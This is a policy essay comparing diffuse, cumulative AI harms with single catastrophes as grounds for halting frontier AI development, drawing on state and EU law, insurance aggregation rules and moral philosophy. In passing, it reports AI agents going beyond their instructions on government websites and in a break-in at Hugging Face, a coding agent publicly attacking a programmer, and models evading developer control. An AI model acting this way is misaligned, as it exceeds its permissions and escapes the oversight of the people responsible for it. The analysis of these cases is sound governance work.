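# Diffuse and Cumulative AI Harms versus Single Catastrophes as Triggers for Halting Frontier AI Development

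## Halts, triggers and the two kinds of harm

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. These models can write software, hold a conversation for hours, or work through a long task on a computer with little supervision. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines frontier AI by what it can do and sets no minimum size or training cost, so a model can count as frontier AI one year and not the next.

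A developer trains such a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers against examples until it performs well. Deployment comes after training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as putting a system into operational use and making it available to users in real settings. Inference, which means running the finished model to get answers, takes far less hardware than training.

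Researchers, campaigners and, recently, AI companies' own employees have asked for ways to stop or slow frontier AI development should it become too dangerous. In the proposals, governments tend to act only after a single catastrophe. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), for instance, describes a plan called Last-minute Wake-up, in which world leaders do little until substantial harm has occurred, then respond to an acute emergency, and only afterwards build a worldwide system for monitoring AI chips. But much of the harm that people now attribute to AI accumulates through separate incidents, such as suicides in different countries after months of talking to a chatbot, or a steady run of frauds and break-ins. Could the total harm from such incidents ever justify a halt?

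### What a halt stops

A halt is a stop to some AI activity, required or voluntary, that lasts until stated conditions hold. Because the activity can vary, people use the word for two measures with very different effects on the public, which causes much of the confusion about halts.

A development halt stops the training of new frontier models, whether or not existing ones stay in use. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives the clearest design. Governments would ban training runs above a set amount of computation, move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, restrict research that would help people get round the limit, and inspect one another for compliance. Barnett targets training rather than use because a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, which makes training much easier to find and stop. Everyone could keep using the models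 they already had, so a chatbot that was already causing diffuse harm could go on harming its users.

A deployment halt stops a developer from offering a model, product or feature to some or all users. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both for every customer, while its other models stayed available. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, and that Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after the company had trained a filter against the technique that worried the government. As Anthropic described it, the order restricted access to the two models but not the training of the next one.

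The nearest thing to a development halt so far has been voluntary and partial. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold but continued smaller-scale training. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reported that the company paused training of its latest models again in late September, after its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites.

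Slowing development is different from halting it. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean moderating when AIs above a given capability level appear in a jurisdiction. A government can do that without ever halting development.

### What sets a halt off

A trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, that starts a halt or another set response when it is met. Most existing proposals tie the trigger to the amount of computation used in training or to a model's capabilities. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a global "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent any training run above a set number of arithmetic operations. They prefer this ceiling to testing models for dangerous abilities, because a test can miss a danger that nobody thought of, and they would have experts revise it as training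 grows more efficient. Regulatory proposals often set the first threshold at 10²⁵ operations.

AI companies mostly base their triggers on capability. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), their published safety frameworks name levels of ability that would set off mandatory responses, such as a pause in deployment. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) criticizes the thresholds for lacking clear definitions and the frameworks for seldom specifying the tests that would detect a breach. One developer, Magic, promises to delay or pause development "in the worst case", but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) faults it for giving no explicit threshold for doing so.

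Designers want both kinds of trigger to fire before anyone gets hurt. A trigger based on measured harm can fire only after people have been hurt, which is a serious drawback when the feared harm is irreversible and a much smaller one when the harm accumulates gradually.

The June order was a halt without a trigger fixed in advance, because the government published no standard beforehand. Anthropic objected that a narrow way around its safeguards should not be enough to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI's August pause came closer to having such a trigger. One of its two stated reasons was preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" cybersecurity level in the company's own framework. The other was a break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI platform Hugging Face, and no threshold existed for that kind of event.

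A trigger also can't stop anything unless somebody has the power to act on it. Perez had two language models independently code about 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm, and found no stop of any kind in about 80% of the 1,213 kept for analysis. That figure is rough at best, because it comes from machine coding of press-based records. The results still suggest that for fraud, deepfakes and biased risk scoring, there was usually a practical way to intervene, but no one had clear authority to use it.

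### The shapes harm can take

A discrete catastrophe is severe harm from one event with an identifiable start, place and cause. Diffuse harm is spread over many people, and each case is too small or too uncertain to count as a catastrophe. Even a death can be too uncertain if nobody can tell whether a chatbot contributed to it, and such a death will not prompt a government to act the way a bombing does.

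Cumulative harm is the total of separate harms over a stated period. Someone has to choose that period, and a longer one can give a larger total even if the product is no more dangerous. For example, five deaths a month add up to 60 in a year and 300 in five years.

Harms compound when they make one another worse, so that the total damage is greater than the sum of the separate harms. For example, cloned voices could make bank fraud so common that customers stop answering calls from their real banks. They would then miss the banks' warnings, which would make further fraud easier. Theories of accumulative existential risk extend this idea to the collapse of civilisation.

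A standing condition is harm that continues across a population with no clear beginning or end. The term comes from Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, who built a procedure for deciding which AI incidents deserve international attention and tried it on ten cases. It worked reliably for severe events with a clear onset, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign, but psychological harm from chatbots was harder to handle. Harm that is constant and widespread always meets any criterion about spread across borders, so officials would either get constant alerts or turn them off. Gomez and colleagues instead propose a tolerance, which is a level or rate of harm, set in advance, above which someone must respond. Alerts would then occur when harm rose abnormally, a principle that they found in no existing AI framework. The weakness is that if harm was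 already high when measurement began, that level would be treated as normal unless someone also set an absolute ceiling.

### Four cases

Four hypothetical cases show where these definitions work and where they are hard to apply. Their figures are close to the thresholds in California's SB 53, which are more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

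If an AI-aided attack killed 60 people in a day, it would be a discrete catastrophe with a date and a place. Everyone could see that the attack caused the deaths, but the model's contribution would be harder to establish. If the attackers could have found the same help in a library, the model's share of the deaths might be close to zero. Bengio and colleagues use the term "marginal risk" for what a model adds to the risk that existing models and other technologies already pose, and that quantity is open to dispute even after a catastrophe.

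**Sixty people die over a year, each after long chatbot use.** The cumulative harm equals that of the attack. The harm is diffuse, and if deaths ran at about the same rate before and after that year, it is a standing condition and the year is only the period chosen for counting. The chatbot may not have caused these deaths. Suppose they are suicides, the chatbot has 100 million users, and 10 in every 100,000 users, or 10,000 people, would have died by suicide that year without it. If one user in a hundred talks to the chatbot for hours a day, and those users are at no more risk than the rest, about 100 of the 10,000 deaths would follow long chatbot use by coincidence. All 60 known cases could be among those 100. They could equally be part of a much larger number, since few people's chat histories are ever disclosed. The 100 expected deaths are the baseline, the harm expected without the AI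 system, and only deaths above it are excess harm.

If a million people each lost $1,000 to fraud, the total would be $1 billion, but hardly any of the victims would make the news. Each loss would be certain and easy to measure, unlike the chatbot's part in a suicide, but it would be unclear how many of the frauds needed AI. There might also be no single model to switch off, if the fraudsters worked separately and used different models, some of them free to download.

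**One faulty model release harms thousands of users separately.** This case doesn't fit neatly into either kind of harm. It has a start date (the release) and a cause (the fault), but no single location, and no individual injury is a catastrophe. It belongs with diffuse harm because the injuries are scattered, but the common cause makes it far easier to address, because investigators can compare users before and after the release and the developer can withdraw the version. Gomez and colleagues group incidents that share a cause and rate the severity of the group. They tried this on the sexualised images that users of the chatbot Grok made of people without their consent, at about 6,700 an hour at the peak. A single image might rate 2 or 3 on a five-point scale, and all the images together 4 or 5. But when they applied the scale's numerical descriptors to the case, no single category of harm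 reached 4.

### The argument for a halt

Anyone who wants to get from cases like these to a halt has to establish five premises:

1. The total harm is large enough.
2. AI causes enough of it.
3. A halt would reduce the harm, or the danger that the harm reveals.
4. Milder measures would not suffice.
5. Officials can measure the threshold and apply it.

Each kind of halt needs a separate argument. Withdrawing the faulty release would reduce the harm it does, but stopping the training of its successor would not, and might delay the fix.

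A discrete catastrophe makes premises 1, 2 and 5 easier to show. Sixty deaths in a day is clearly a great deal of harm, and nobody has to choose a period or add up separate harms to see it. Investigators have only one chain of events to trace when they assess the AI's part, though that part may still be disputed. Officials can apply a threshold such as "more than 50 deaths in one event" within days.

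A halt trigger based on diffuse harm would need a reliable count of that harm, and the existing counts are poor. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards logged about 2,700 records in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025, and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. These records are media reports that software collects and sorts, and the World Internet Conference warns against reading their growth as growth in actual incidents. Increased press interest in AI could therefore set off a trigger tied to this count.

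A single catastrophe does not support Premise 3 in the same way. If the attackers used a model that is already on thousands of computers, a ban on training the next one does not take it away from them. The second half of the premise, about the danger that harm reveals, may matter more. None of the 2026 halts was based on a large total amount of harm. Anthropic knew of no harmful result from the technique behind the June order, and Condon reported that the September incidents did not appear to have exposed any non-public information. OpenAI stopped because of what its agents' behaviour implied about more capable models. Diffuse harm could in principle also justify a halt when the total is modest, if it showed that a developer cannot predict how its models treat vulnerable people. It is much less clear that anyone could learn much about the next model from a run of frauds.

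Most officials would probably reject premise 4. The World Internet Conference sorts risks by urgency and potential consequences. For harm that is frequent but local in each instance, which would include fraud, it recommends rapid response and containment. For widespread effects that build up slowly, it recommends long-term monitoring and adjustments such as support for workers changing jobs. It reserves evaluation before deployment, and possible postponement, for risks that are urgent, widespread and hard to reverse. It says a concentration of similar incidents should prompt reassessment, but it sets no numerical threshold at which repeated frauds would become a reason to halt rather than a matter for rapid response.

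## How laws and insurers count harm: by incident, by cause or by total

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Section 22757.11, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models)* (2025), defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must also arise from "a single incident involving a frontier model" doing one of the things the statute lists.

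The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evaded the control of its developer or user; or, with no meaningful human oversight, carried out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

The single-incident condition applies to deaths as well as property damage, although it appears next to property damage in the text. The list of conduct is attached to the same phrase. If that phrase applied only to property damage, deaths would count however widely they were spread and whatever the model had done, which can't be right. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, describes both deaths and damage as arising from one incident.

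Sixty suicides in a year among users of one chatbot therefore fall outside the definition, because they are not a single incident in any ordinary sense and because encouraging a suicide is not one of the listed crimes. Fraud comes closer, since the list includes theft "by false pretense", but the definition covers only theft that a model carries out unsupervised. A fraudster who uses a chatbot to write better emails is supervising it, so that case falls outside the definition too.

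The committee deliberately kept the act narrow, following advice to concentrate on marginal risk. It explained that each kind of listed conduct would once have required expert knowledge. The law firm Goodwin likewise describes the act as aimed at catastrophic risk rather than more immediate problems such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy.

Even a qualifying catastrophe would not give California the power to halt anything. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true counts, but so do some incidents with far less harm. A single death or injury is enough if it results from a loss of control over the model, or from someone stealing or tampering with its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). A model deceiving its developer to get round its controls also counts,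 even if nobody is hurt, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the Attorney General can sue them for up to $1 million per violation. This could indirectly lead to a halt, because a company could be fined for breaking a promise in its framework to pause under certain conditions. But the framework concerns catastrophic risk as the act defines it, so a promise to pause over diffuse harm would probably not be enforceable this way. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce yearly aggregate figures on critical safety incidents, but these will cover only incidents that developers or members of the public individually reported as critical.

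### When many losses are one incident

SB 53 does not define "incident". Insurance lawyers have argued for decades over a similar question, when to count many losses as one, because large sums depend on it. Suppose a reinsurer, which insures other insurers, agrees to pay whatever part of each loss exceeds $10 million, and an insurer then faces 2,000 claims of $50,000. The reinsurer owes $90 million if the claims count as one loss of $100 million, but nothing if they count as 2,000 separate losses. If the contract capped the reinsurer's payment for each loss instead of setting a minimum, the reinsurer would argue that the claims were a single loss.

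The wording of an insurance policy determines which losses are grouped together, and the leading English case on that wording is *Axa Re v Field*, which the House of Lords decided in 1996. It arose from heavy losses at the Lloyd's insurance market, where investors had sued the agents who underwrote risks on their behalf. The agents' liability policies grouped claims that had one "originating cause", while the reinsurance behind those policies grouped losses that arose from one "event". The judges held that the two phrases mean different things. In Lord Mustill's account, an event happens at a particular time, in a particular place and in a particular way. A cause is a much looser concept and can be a continuing state of affairs, or even the absence of something. An underwriter's persistently bad judgement could therefore be the originating cause of hundreds of losses without being an event.

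Later cases show that the two phrases can produce very different counts. In *Spire Healthcare v Royal & Sun Alliance* (2022), the Court of Appeal traced claims from hundreds of patients to one original cause, a surgeon who had operated improperly over many years. In *Aioi Nissay Dowa v Heraldglen* (2013), the Commercial Court upheld arbitrators who had counted the two aircraft strikes on the World Trade Center as two events. If an "incident" is like an event, even a discrete catastrophe may count as more than one incident.

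To compare the two approaches, suppose the faulty model release leads unsupervised AI agents to cheat 12,000 small businesses out of $100,000 each over two months. The conduct is on California's list and the losses total $1.2 billion, so whether they meet the threshold depends only on whether they are counted together or separately.

A lawyer for the state would argue that the event was the release, which happened on a known date and in a known way. The developer has the better argument, because SB 53 concerns an incident in which the model does something on the list, and releasing a model is the developer's act. The model stole from 12,000 businesses in different places over two months, without a common plan. That looks like 12,000 incidents of $100,000 each, all far below the threshold. A single incident would be much easier to argue if the agents had coordinated a raid on all the businesses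 in one night.

Counting by originating cause gives the opposite result. One fault led to every theft, so the thefts count as one loss of $1.2 billion. But it is unclear how far back to trace the cause. If the fault came from a training method that the developer also used for its next three models, the method could equally be considered the cause, and the losses from all four models would be counted together. If competitors use the method too, their losses might also be included. A trigger based on causes would need a limit, perhaps that the cause must be a defect that one developer could correct.

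Sixty deaths after long chatbot use could also count together by cause if investigators showed that one tendency of the product, such as agreeing with whatever a distressed user said, caused them, though that would be hard to prove. A million frauds by unconnected criminals using different models share neither an event nor a cause, so only a total over a stated period would capture them.

### The broader definitions that lawmakers dropped

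California and New York both passed bills with broader definitions of harm before adopting definitions limited to a single incident. Both earlier bills came close to counting harm by cause, though neither used insurance terms.

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), concerned "critical harm". This included mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure". It also included the same amount of harm from a model that committed serious crimes with limited human oversight. This second kind of harm did not have to come from one incident, so the 12,000 thefts would have qualified. A final clause covered other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity, which might have given a court some room to consider harm that built up gradually.

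The bill also came much closer to creating a power to halt development. Before training a covered model, developers would have had to build in the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", which included stopping training, and state in writing when they would use it. The bill would have prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it would have let the Attorney General seek a court order against violations. It set no trigger for a shutdown, however, and left developers to choose the conditions.

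Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he agreed in his veto message that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", but objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost rather than by where people used them. In the passages the committee reproduced, he does not discuss how the bill counted harm. SB 53 nevertheless dropped SB 1047's reference to a series of attacks, its shutdown requirement and its ban on risky releases.

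New York made the same change within a single law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, originally defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused or materially enabled by a developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model. The harm had to come through a weapon of mass destruction or a model's unsupervised criminal conduct, but it could result from any number of incidents. The original text prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if that would create an unreasonable risk of such harm, and the Attorney General could ask a court to enforce the prohibition.

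Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The replacement text from the New York State Senate (2026) omits the ban on deployment and repeats California's definition almost word for word, including the requirement that the harm come from a single incident. This makes the new threshold far more lenient on diffuse harm, even though the number of people who must be harmed falls from 100 to just over 50.

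Although New York's amendment made it harder to add injuries together, it made it easier to connect a model to a given injury. Under the 2025 text, harm inflicted by a human being counted only if the developer's activities were a "substantial factor" and the person's conduct was a foreseeable "probable consequence" of them. The amendment replaced these tests with a broad standard, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

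Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, report that the amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require incident reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state's financial services regulator will have broad authority to write rules under the act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a flexibility that California's law lacks. The regulator might use this authority to require pooled figures on smaller harms, though it could not change the statutory definition.

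Federal law could override both states' acts. The same law firm warns that they could be prime targets of President Trump's order that agencies challenge burdensome state rules on AI. But a federal replacement might not count harm differently. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill dated 22 July, sets the same thresholds and also requires the harm to come from a single incident. It adds a comma before "arising", which makes it clearer that the single-incident condition applies to deaths as well as property. The bill's reporting rules are broader in one respect, since a stolen model or a loss of control would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt.

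### The European Union's two definitions

The EU's AI Act combines a very low threshold for individual cases with a broad concept of risk to society. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. One death is enough, so sixty chatbot-linked deaths could produce sixty reports if the provider accepted that its system had contributed to each. But the definition doesn't specify what those reports amount to beyond sixty separate incidents.

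Article 3(65) defines "systemic risk" without requiring an incident. It covers risks that can spread at scale and that have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of a model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Diffuse harm fits much of this description. But the risk must also be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A tendency to agree with distressed users isn't obviously such a capability, since much weaker chatbots can have it too.

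Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request, where necessary and appropriate, that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act contain no such power. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the act's timetable, the Commission could use these powers from 2 August 2026. It can seek a halt to deployment without waiting for a single large incident, but Article 93 sets no level of harm at which it must act. The article also does not cover stopping the training of a new model.

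### Trying the definitions on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues tested how much these choices matter in practice. They took 27 features that rules on AI, public health, finance and other fields use to rank incidents, and reduced them to eight criteria that an assessor applies in order.

The assessor first decides whether AI was a causal factor and whether existing law excludes the field, as it often does for military uses. Help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control then automatically receive the highest rating, even if no one has been hurt yet. For all other incidents, the assessor looks for earlier ones with the same root cause within a set period and, if there are any, rates them together with the new one. The assessor then considers the type of harm and its severity, on a scale from 1 to 5. The last three criteria are whether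 containing the harm requires several countries, whether permanent damage in one country affects others, and whether a near miss revealed a weakness that exists elsewhere.

An incident escalates, meaning it calls for international coordination, if it is on the immediate list or if it reaches level 4 and crosses borders. Lesser warning signs produce an alert, and assessors discard the rest. The results for the ten incidents are as follows.

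| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| State-sponsored cyber-espionage with Anthropic's Claude Code | Escalate |
| Non-consensual sexualised images made with Grok | Escalate |
| Exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert |
| Psychological harm from chatbots, across several providers | Escalate |
| AI coding agent that publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert |
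| Alleged ricin plot in India, with AI's role unconfirmed | Discard |
| Reported Israeli military targeting systems | Discard |
| OpenAI's alleged failure to warn authorities about a future school shooter | Discard |
| Influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence | Escalate |
| Russian-linked websites that planted disinformation in AI training data | Escalate |

The espionage campaign escalated immediately, but the sexualised images and the psychological harm did so only after the assessors had clustered the individual cases. For a single conversation or picture, nobody could say whether the harm would have happened without the AI, and the harm was too minor to escalate on its own. Clustering by root cause is similar to the insurers' originating cause and has the same weakness. The psychological cases involved several companies' chatbots, so their shared cause has to be something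 as general as how people and chatbots interact.

The recorded outcome depends not only on clustering but also on the assessors' judgement that the harm as a whole was severe. The psychological harm and the Grok images both fell short of level 4 in every category. Each cluster scored 3 in several categories, but the procedure has no way to combine those scores, so under the written rule neither should have escalated. The assessors' judgement may well be right, but a company facing a halt would contest it.

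Gomez and colleagues identify four design patterns that cause existing rules to miss harm. One is waiting for confirmed harm when the danger calls for earlier action. Their example is SB 53, which they say makes stolen model weights reportable only after death, injury or property damage, but that wording comes from the act's whistleblower protections. The act's reporting duty for stolen weights is narrower and does not cover theft that causes only property damage. International health rules, by contrast, require a country to report a single case of smallpox.

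Some laws, such as California's SB 53, also assess each incident alone, whereas EU rules already make financial firms add up related computer failures. Other laws set thresholds that nobody can apply in practice. For example, a developer can't easily tell from its own data whether it has breached an obligation that protects fundamental rights. California's precise numbers avoid this problem, but they miss a breach that causes documented psychological harm to 10,000 people without reaching 50 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Rules built for discrete events are also applied to standing conditions, for which the researchers propose tolerances instead.

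Ten cases can show that such gaps exist, but not how common they are. The researchers chose the incidents to cover particular kinds of risk, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have classified some of them differently. They also tested their criteria themselves, mostly on incidents that were already notorious. A fairer test would include a few hundred ordinary complaints, to measure how often clustering makes unrelated cases look like an emergency. That error rate matters more for a halt than for the escalation Gomez and colleagues had in mind, because a mistaken halt could take a product away from millions of people, while a mistaken escalation wastes some officials' time.

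## Whether many small harms weigh as much as one large one

California's SB 53 and similar laws cover 60 deaths in one attack but not 60 deaths spread over a year. Judging whether that is defensible requires separating two comparisons that people often confuse. The first is between equally severe harms that are grouped differently, such as 60 deaths in a day and 60 deaths over a year. The second is between many minor harms and a few grave ones, such as a million losses of $1,000 and 60 deaths. Someone can believe that scattered deaths matter as much as simultaneous ones and still deny that any number of small financial losses could be as bad as a death.

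### Minor harms against grave ones

Cost-benefit analysts can compare the frauds with the deaths by using the value of a statistical life, the price government agencies put on small reductions in the risk of dying. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) gives the US Environmental Protection Agency's figure as about $8 million. At that price, losing $1,000 is as bad as running a 1 in 8,000 risk of death. Leaving aside what the fraudsters gain, a million frauds of $1,000 then weigh as much as 125 deaths, about twice the 60 in the chatbot case.

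Some philosophers think harms to different people should not be added together. Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, imagines having a drug that can save either David, who needs all of it, or five strangers, who need a fifth each. Taurek would flip a coin, even if the choice were between 50 people and one. If told that five deaths would be worse than his, David could fairly reply "Worse for whom?", since none of the five would lose more than he would. Taurek treats pain the same way, arguing that many people's mild headaches do not add up to anyone having a migraine.

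On the view that harms to different people don't add up, nobody suffers a billion-dollar loss when a million people each lose $1,000. But this view also doesn't support the single-incident rule, because it implies that 60 deaths in one attack don't add up to more than one death.

In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) argues that Taurek's case depends mainly on the assumption that if a man may save his own arm rather than a stranger's life, anyone else choosing between the two may also save the arm. This is doubtful for a public official, who does not have the man's excuse that the arm is his own.

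Taurek treats officials differently. If a volcano threatens many people at the north end of an island and a few at the south, a Coast Guard captain may well have a duty to sail north. The islanders own the ship jointly, and they would all have agreed beforehand to save the larger number if none of them knew where they would be during an eruption. A halt trigger is also a policy fixed in advance, so this reasoning fits it better than the drug case does. People who agreed to a trigger on these terms would count deaths and have no reason to care whether they came together, since their own chance of dying would be the same either way. Taurek adds that the agreement breaks down if some islanders already know they live in the south. Likewise, people with a history of suicidal crises know that a chatbot may be more dangerous for them than for other users.

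T. M. Scanlon's best-known case against adding up small harms concerns Jones, who is trapped under equipment in a television station's transmitter room and is receiving extremely painful shocks (*What We Owe to Each Other*, quoted in Bertram 2006, *Philosophers and the World Cup*). Rescuers can free him only by cutting the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes, and the match has an hour left. Scanlon would rescue Jones at once, however many people are watching, because he compares Jones's complaint with each viewer's complaint separately. By the same method, no number of $1,000 losses outweighs a death. The 60 chatbot deaths, however, count in full, because each is as serious as any death in the attack.

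Bertram doubts that most people share Scanlon's conviction, and a reader of his post objected that the viewers only miss a benefit while Jones suffers a harm. This objection makes the case a poor guide to fraud, which harms its victims. The case is a better guide to halts, because cutting the broadcast resembles a short deployment halt in which millions of people lose a service so that one person escapes agony. The rescuers, though, know that cutting the broadcast will free Jones and when the service will return.

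Norcross (1997) argues in *Comparing Harms* that enough small harms can outweigh a large one. Enough mutilations would be worse than one death, enough cases of a slightly lesser injury would be worse than those mutilations, and so on down through broken ankles and sprained ankles to mild headaches. If "worse than" is transitive, some number of headaches is worse than a death. Anyone who disagrees has to find a step at which no number of the lesser injuries could outweigh the greater ones, or deny that "worse than" is transitive.

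Norcross also argues that most people already accept this kind of trade. A national 50 mph speed limit would almost certainly save many American lives, yet few people think the government is obliged to impose one, and the benefit of driving faster is convenience. In *Great harms from small benefits grow*, Norcross (1998) uses comparisons of risk to conclude that enough headaches can outweigh a death. He argues that one death is better than exposing five million people to a one-in-a-million risk of death each, which would kill about five of them. But it is better for five million people to run that risk than for each to have a headache for a day, so one death is better than five million such headaches.

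If Norcross is right, a million frauds can outweigh 60 deaths, but small benefits add up too, so this helps the case for a halt less than it seems to. At $8 million each, 60 deaths come to $480 million a year, or $4.80 for each of the chatbot's 100 million users. If the average user would pay $5 a year to keep the product, the benefits outweigh the deaths. Adding the full $1 billion of fraud raises the break-even amount to only $14.80 per user.

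Norcross's treatment of unidentified victims is more useful for setting a trigger. In one of his cases, a dictator plans to spare one of two prisoners, chosen by a random number that a computer will draw at the last second. The vice president unplugs the computer, and both prisoners die. One person too many has died, and there is no fact about which one. Similarly, if investigators found 160 deaths among heavy chatbot users where they expected 100, the 60 excess deaths would matter even if nobody could ever tell which deaths those were.

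A compromise between Norcross's view and Scanlon's one-by-one comparison allows only harms of comparable gravity to be added together. Voorhoeve (2014) calls it Aggregate Relevant Claims in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*. Each person with something at stake has a claim to be helped, which is stronger the more they stand to gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. A claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. One then adds up the claims that count on each side, weighted by strength, and helps the side with the larger total.

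Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, decides which claims count by imagining each person being as partial to themselves as morality allows. Someone facing paraplegia may spend their own resources on preventing it rather than on saving a stranger's life, so enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh a death. Nobody may let a stranger die to prevent their own headache, so no number of headaches can outweigh a death. In an online survey of 532 people, 63.9% gave this pair of answers and 4.1% agreed with Norcross about both conditions. Most respondents were philosophers or philosophy students, and Voorhoeve warns that people interested in the topic were probably overrepresented.

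Voorhoeve's theory is about health and covers only certain harms from natural causes, so applying it to AI takes some guesswork. A person who could save a stranger's life by giving up $1,000 probably ought to do it, unless they would lose their home as a result. Under the theory, most of the million frauds would therefore count for nothing against a death. But officials considering a halt would be weighing the frauds against what users lose when the model is shut off, not against deaths. If the worst-hit user loses a few thousand dollars' worth of work, a $1,000 fraud is comparable, and the million frauds can be added together.

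The 60 deaths are harder to weigh. If they are counted as deaths, they outweigh any amount of lost convenience. But a halt protects future users, and nobody knows which of them would die. The deaths could therefore be counted as a risk of 0.6 in a million a year to each of 100 million people, and each person's claim to avoid that risk is weaker than a claim to avoid a headache. Voorhoeve's view is restricted to harms that are certain to occur, so it doesn't settle which way to count the deaths.

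Critics, including Tomlin in *On Limited Aggregation*, also argue that the view is inconsistent. Suppose the frauds outweigh the users' losses, and officials then learn that one person will die, either a fraud victim if the model stays on or a user who relied on it in a crisis if it is shut off. The two deaths should cancel out. But under this view, a death on each side makes all the financial losses too small to count, so the case for the halt disappears. Voorhoeve sets aside cases that mix large and small claims on one side. Mann defends the view against Tomlin in *The relevance view*.

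Another objection to refusing to add small harms is that doing so repeatedly can leave everyone worse off. *Parfit on aggregation and iteration* (2012) describes a choice between giving one person an extra year of life and giving any number of other people an extra minute each. Suppose a million people face that choice a million times, with a different person in line for the year each time. Always choosing the year gives everyone one more year, while always choosing the minutes gives everyone about a million minutes, or 1.9 years. A regulator who dismissed every small fraud could likewise leave the whole public worse off. The argument is weaker where the grave harm keeps falling on the same vulnerable minority, as chatbot-linked suicide may do.

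### Harm with many small causes

Diffuse harm can also come from many tiny causes. Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. Each torturer presses a button that increases every victim's pain by an amount too small to notice, but together they cause severe pain. Parfit thought that each torturer acts very wrongly. In a variation, only one torturer turns up, on a day when the victims are already in pain from natural causes. Parfit thought this torturer acts wrongly too, because it shouldn't matter whether the rest of the pain comes from other people or from nature.

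The lone torturer is like a chatbot that slightly raises its users' existing risk of suicide. An extra risk of 0.6 in a million is imperceptible to any one user, but among 100 million users it means 60 deaths. The full group of torturers is more like the fraud case, where many models might each make many scams a little more persuasive. A developer can't excuse its part in the harm by saying it is small. But Parfit's case doesn't help show that minor losses to different people add up, because each of his victims ends up in severe pain.

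### The same deaths, together or apart

Regulators of chemical plants and other hazardous sites have long had to decide whether simultaneous deaths deserve extra weight. Many use an F-N curve, which plots the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people against N, with both axes on logarithmic scales. The regulator draws a sloping line across the graph and treats any risk above it as intolerable.

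The slope of the line determines how much extra weight large accidents get. Suppose a regulator tolerates an accident that kills ten or more people once in 1,000 years. With a slope of -1, an accident with 100 times the deaths must be 100 times rarer, so one that kills 1,000 or more may happen once in 100,000 years. With a slope of -2, it must be 10,000 times rarer, or once in 10 million years. Rheinberger and Treich treat any slope steeper than -1 as a sign of catastrophe aversion, a preference for deaths to be less bunched when the expected number is the same.

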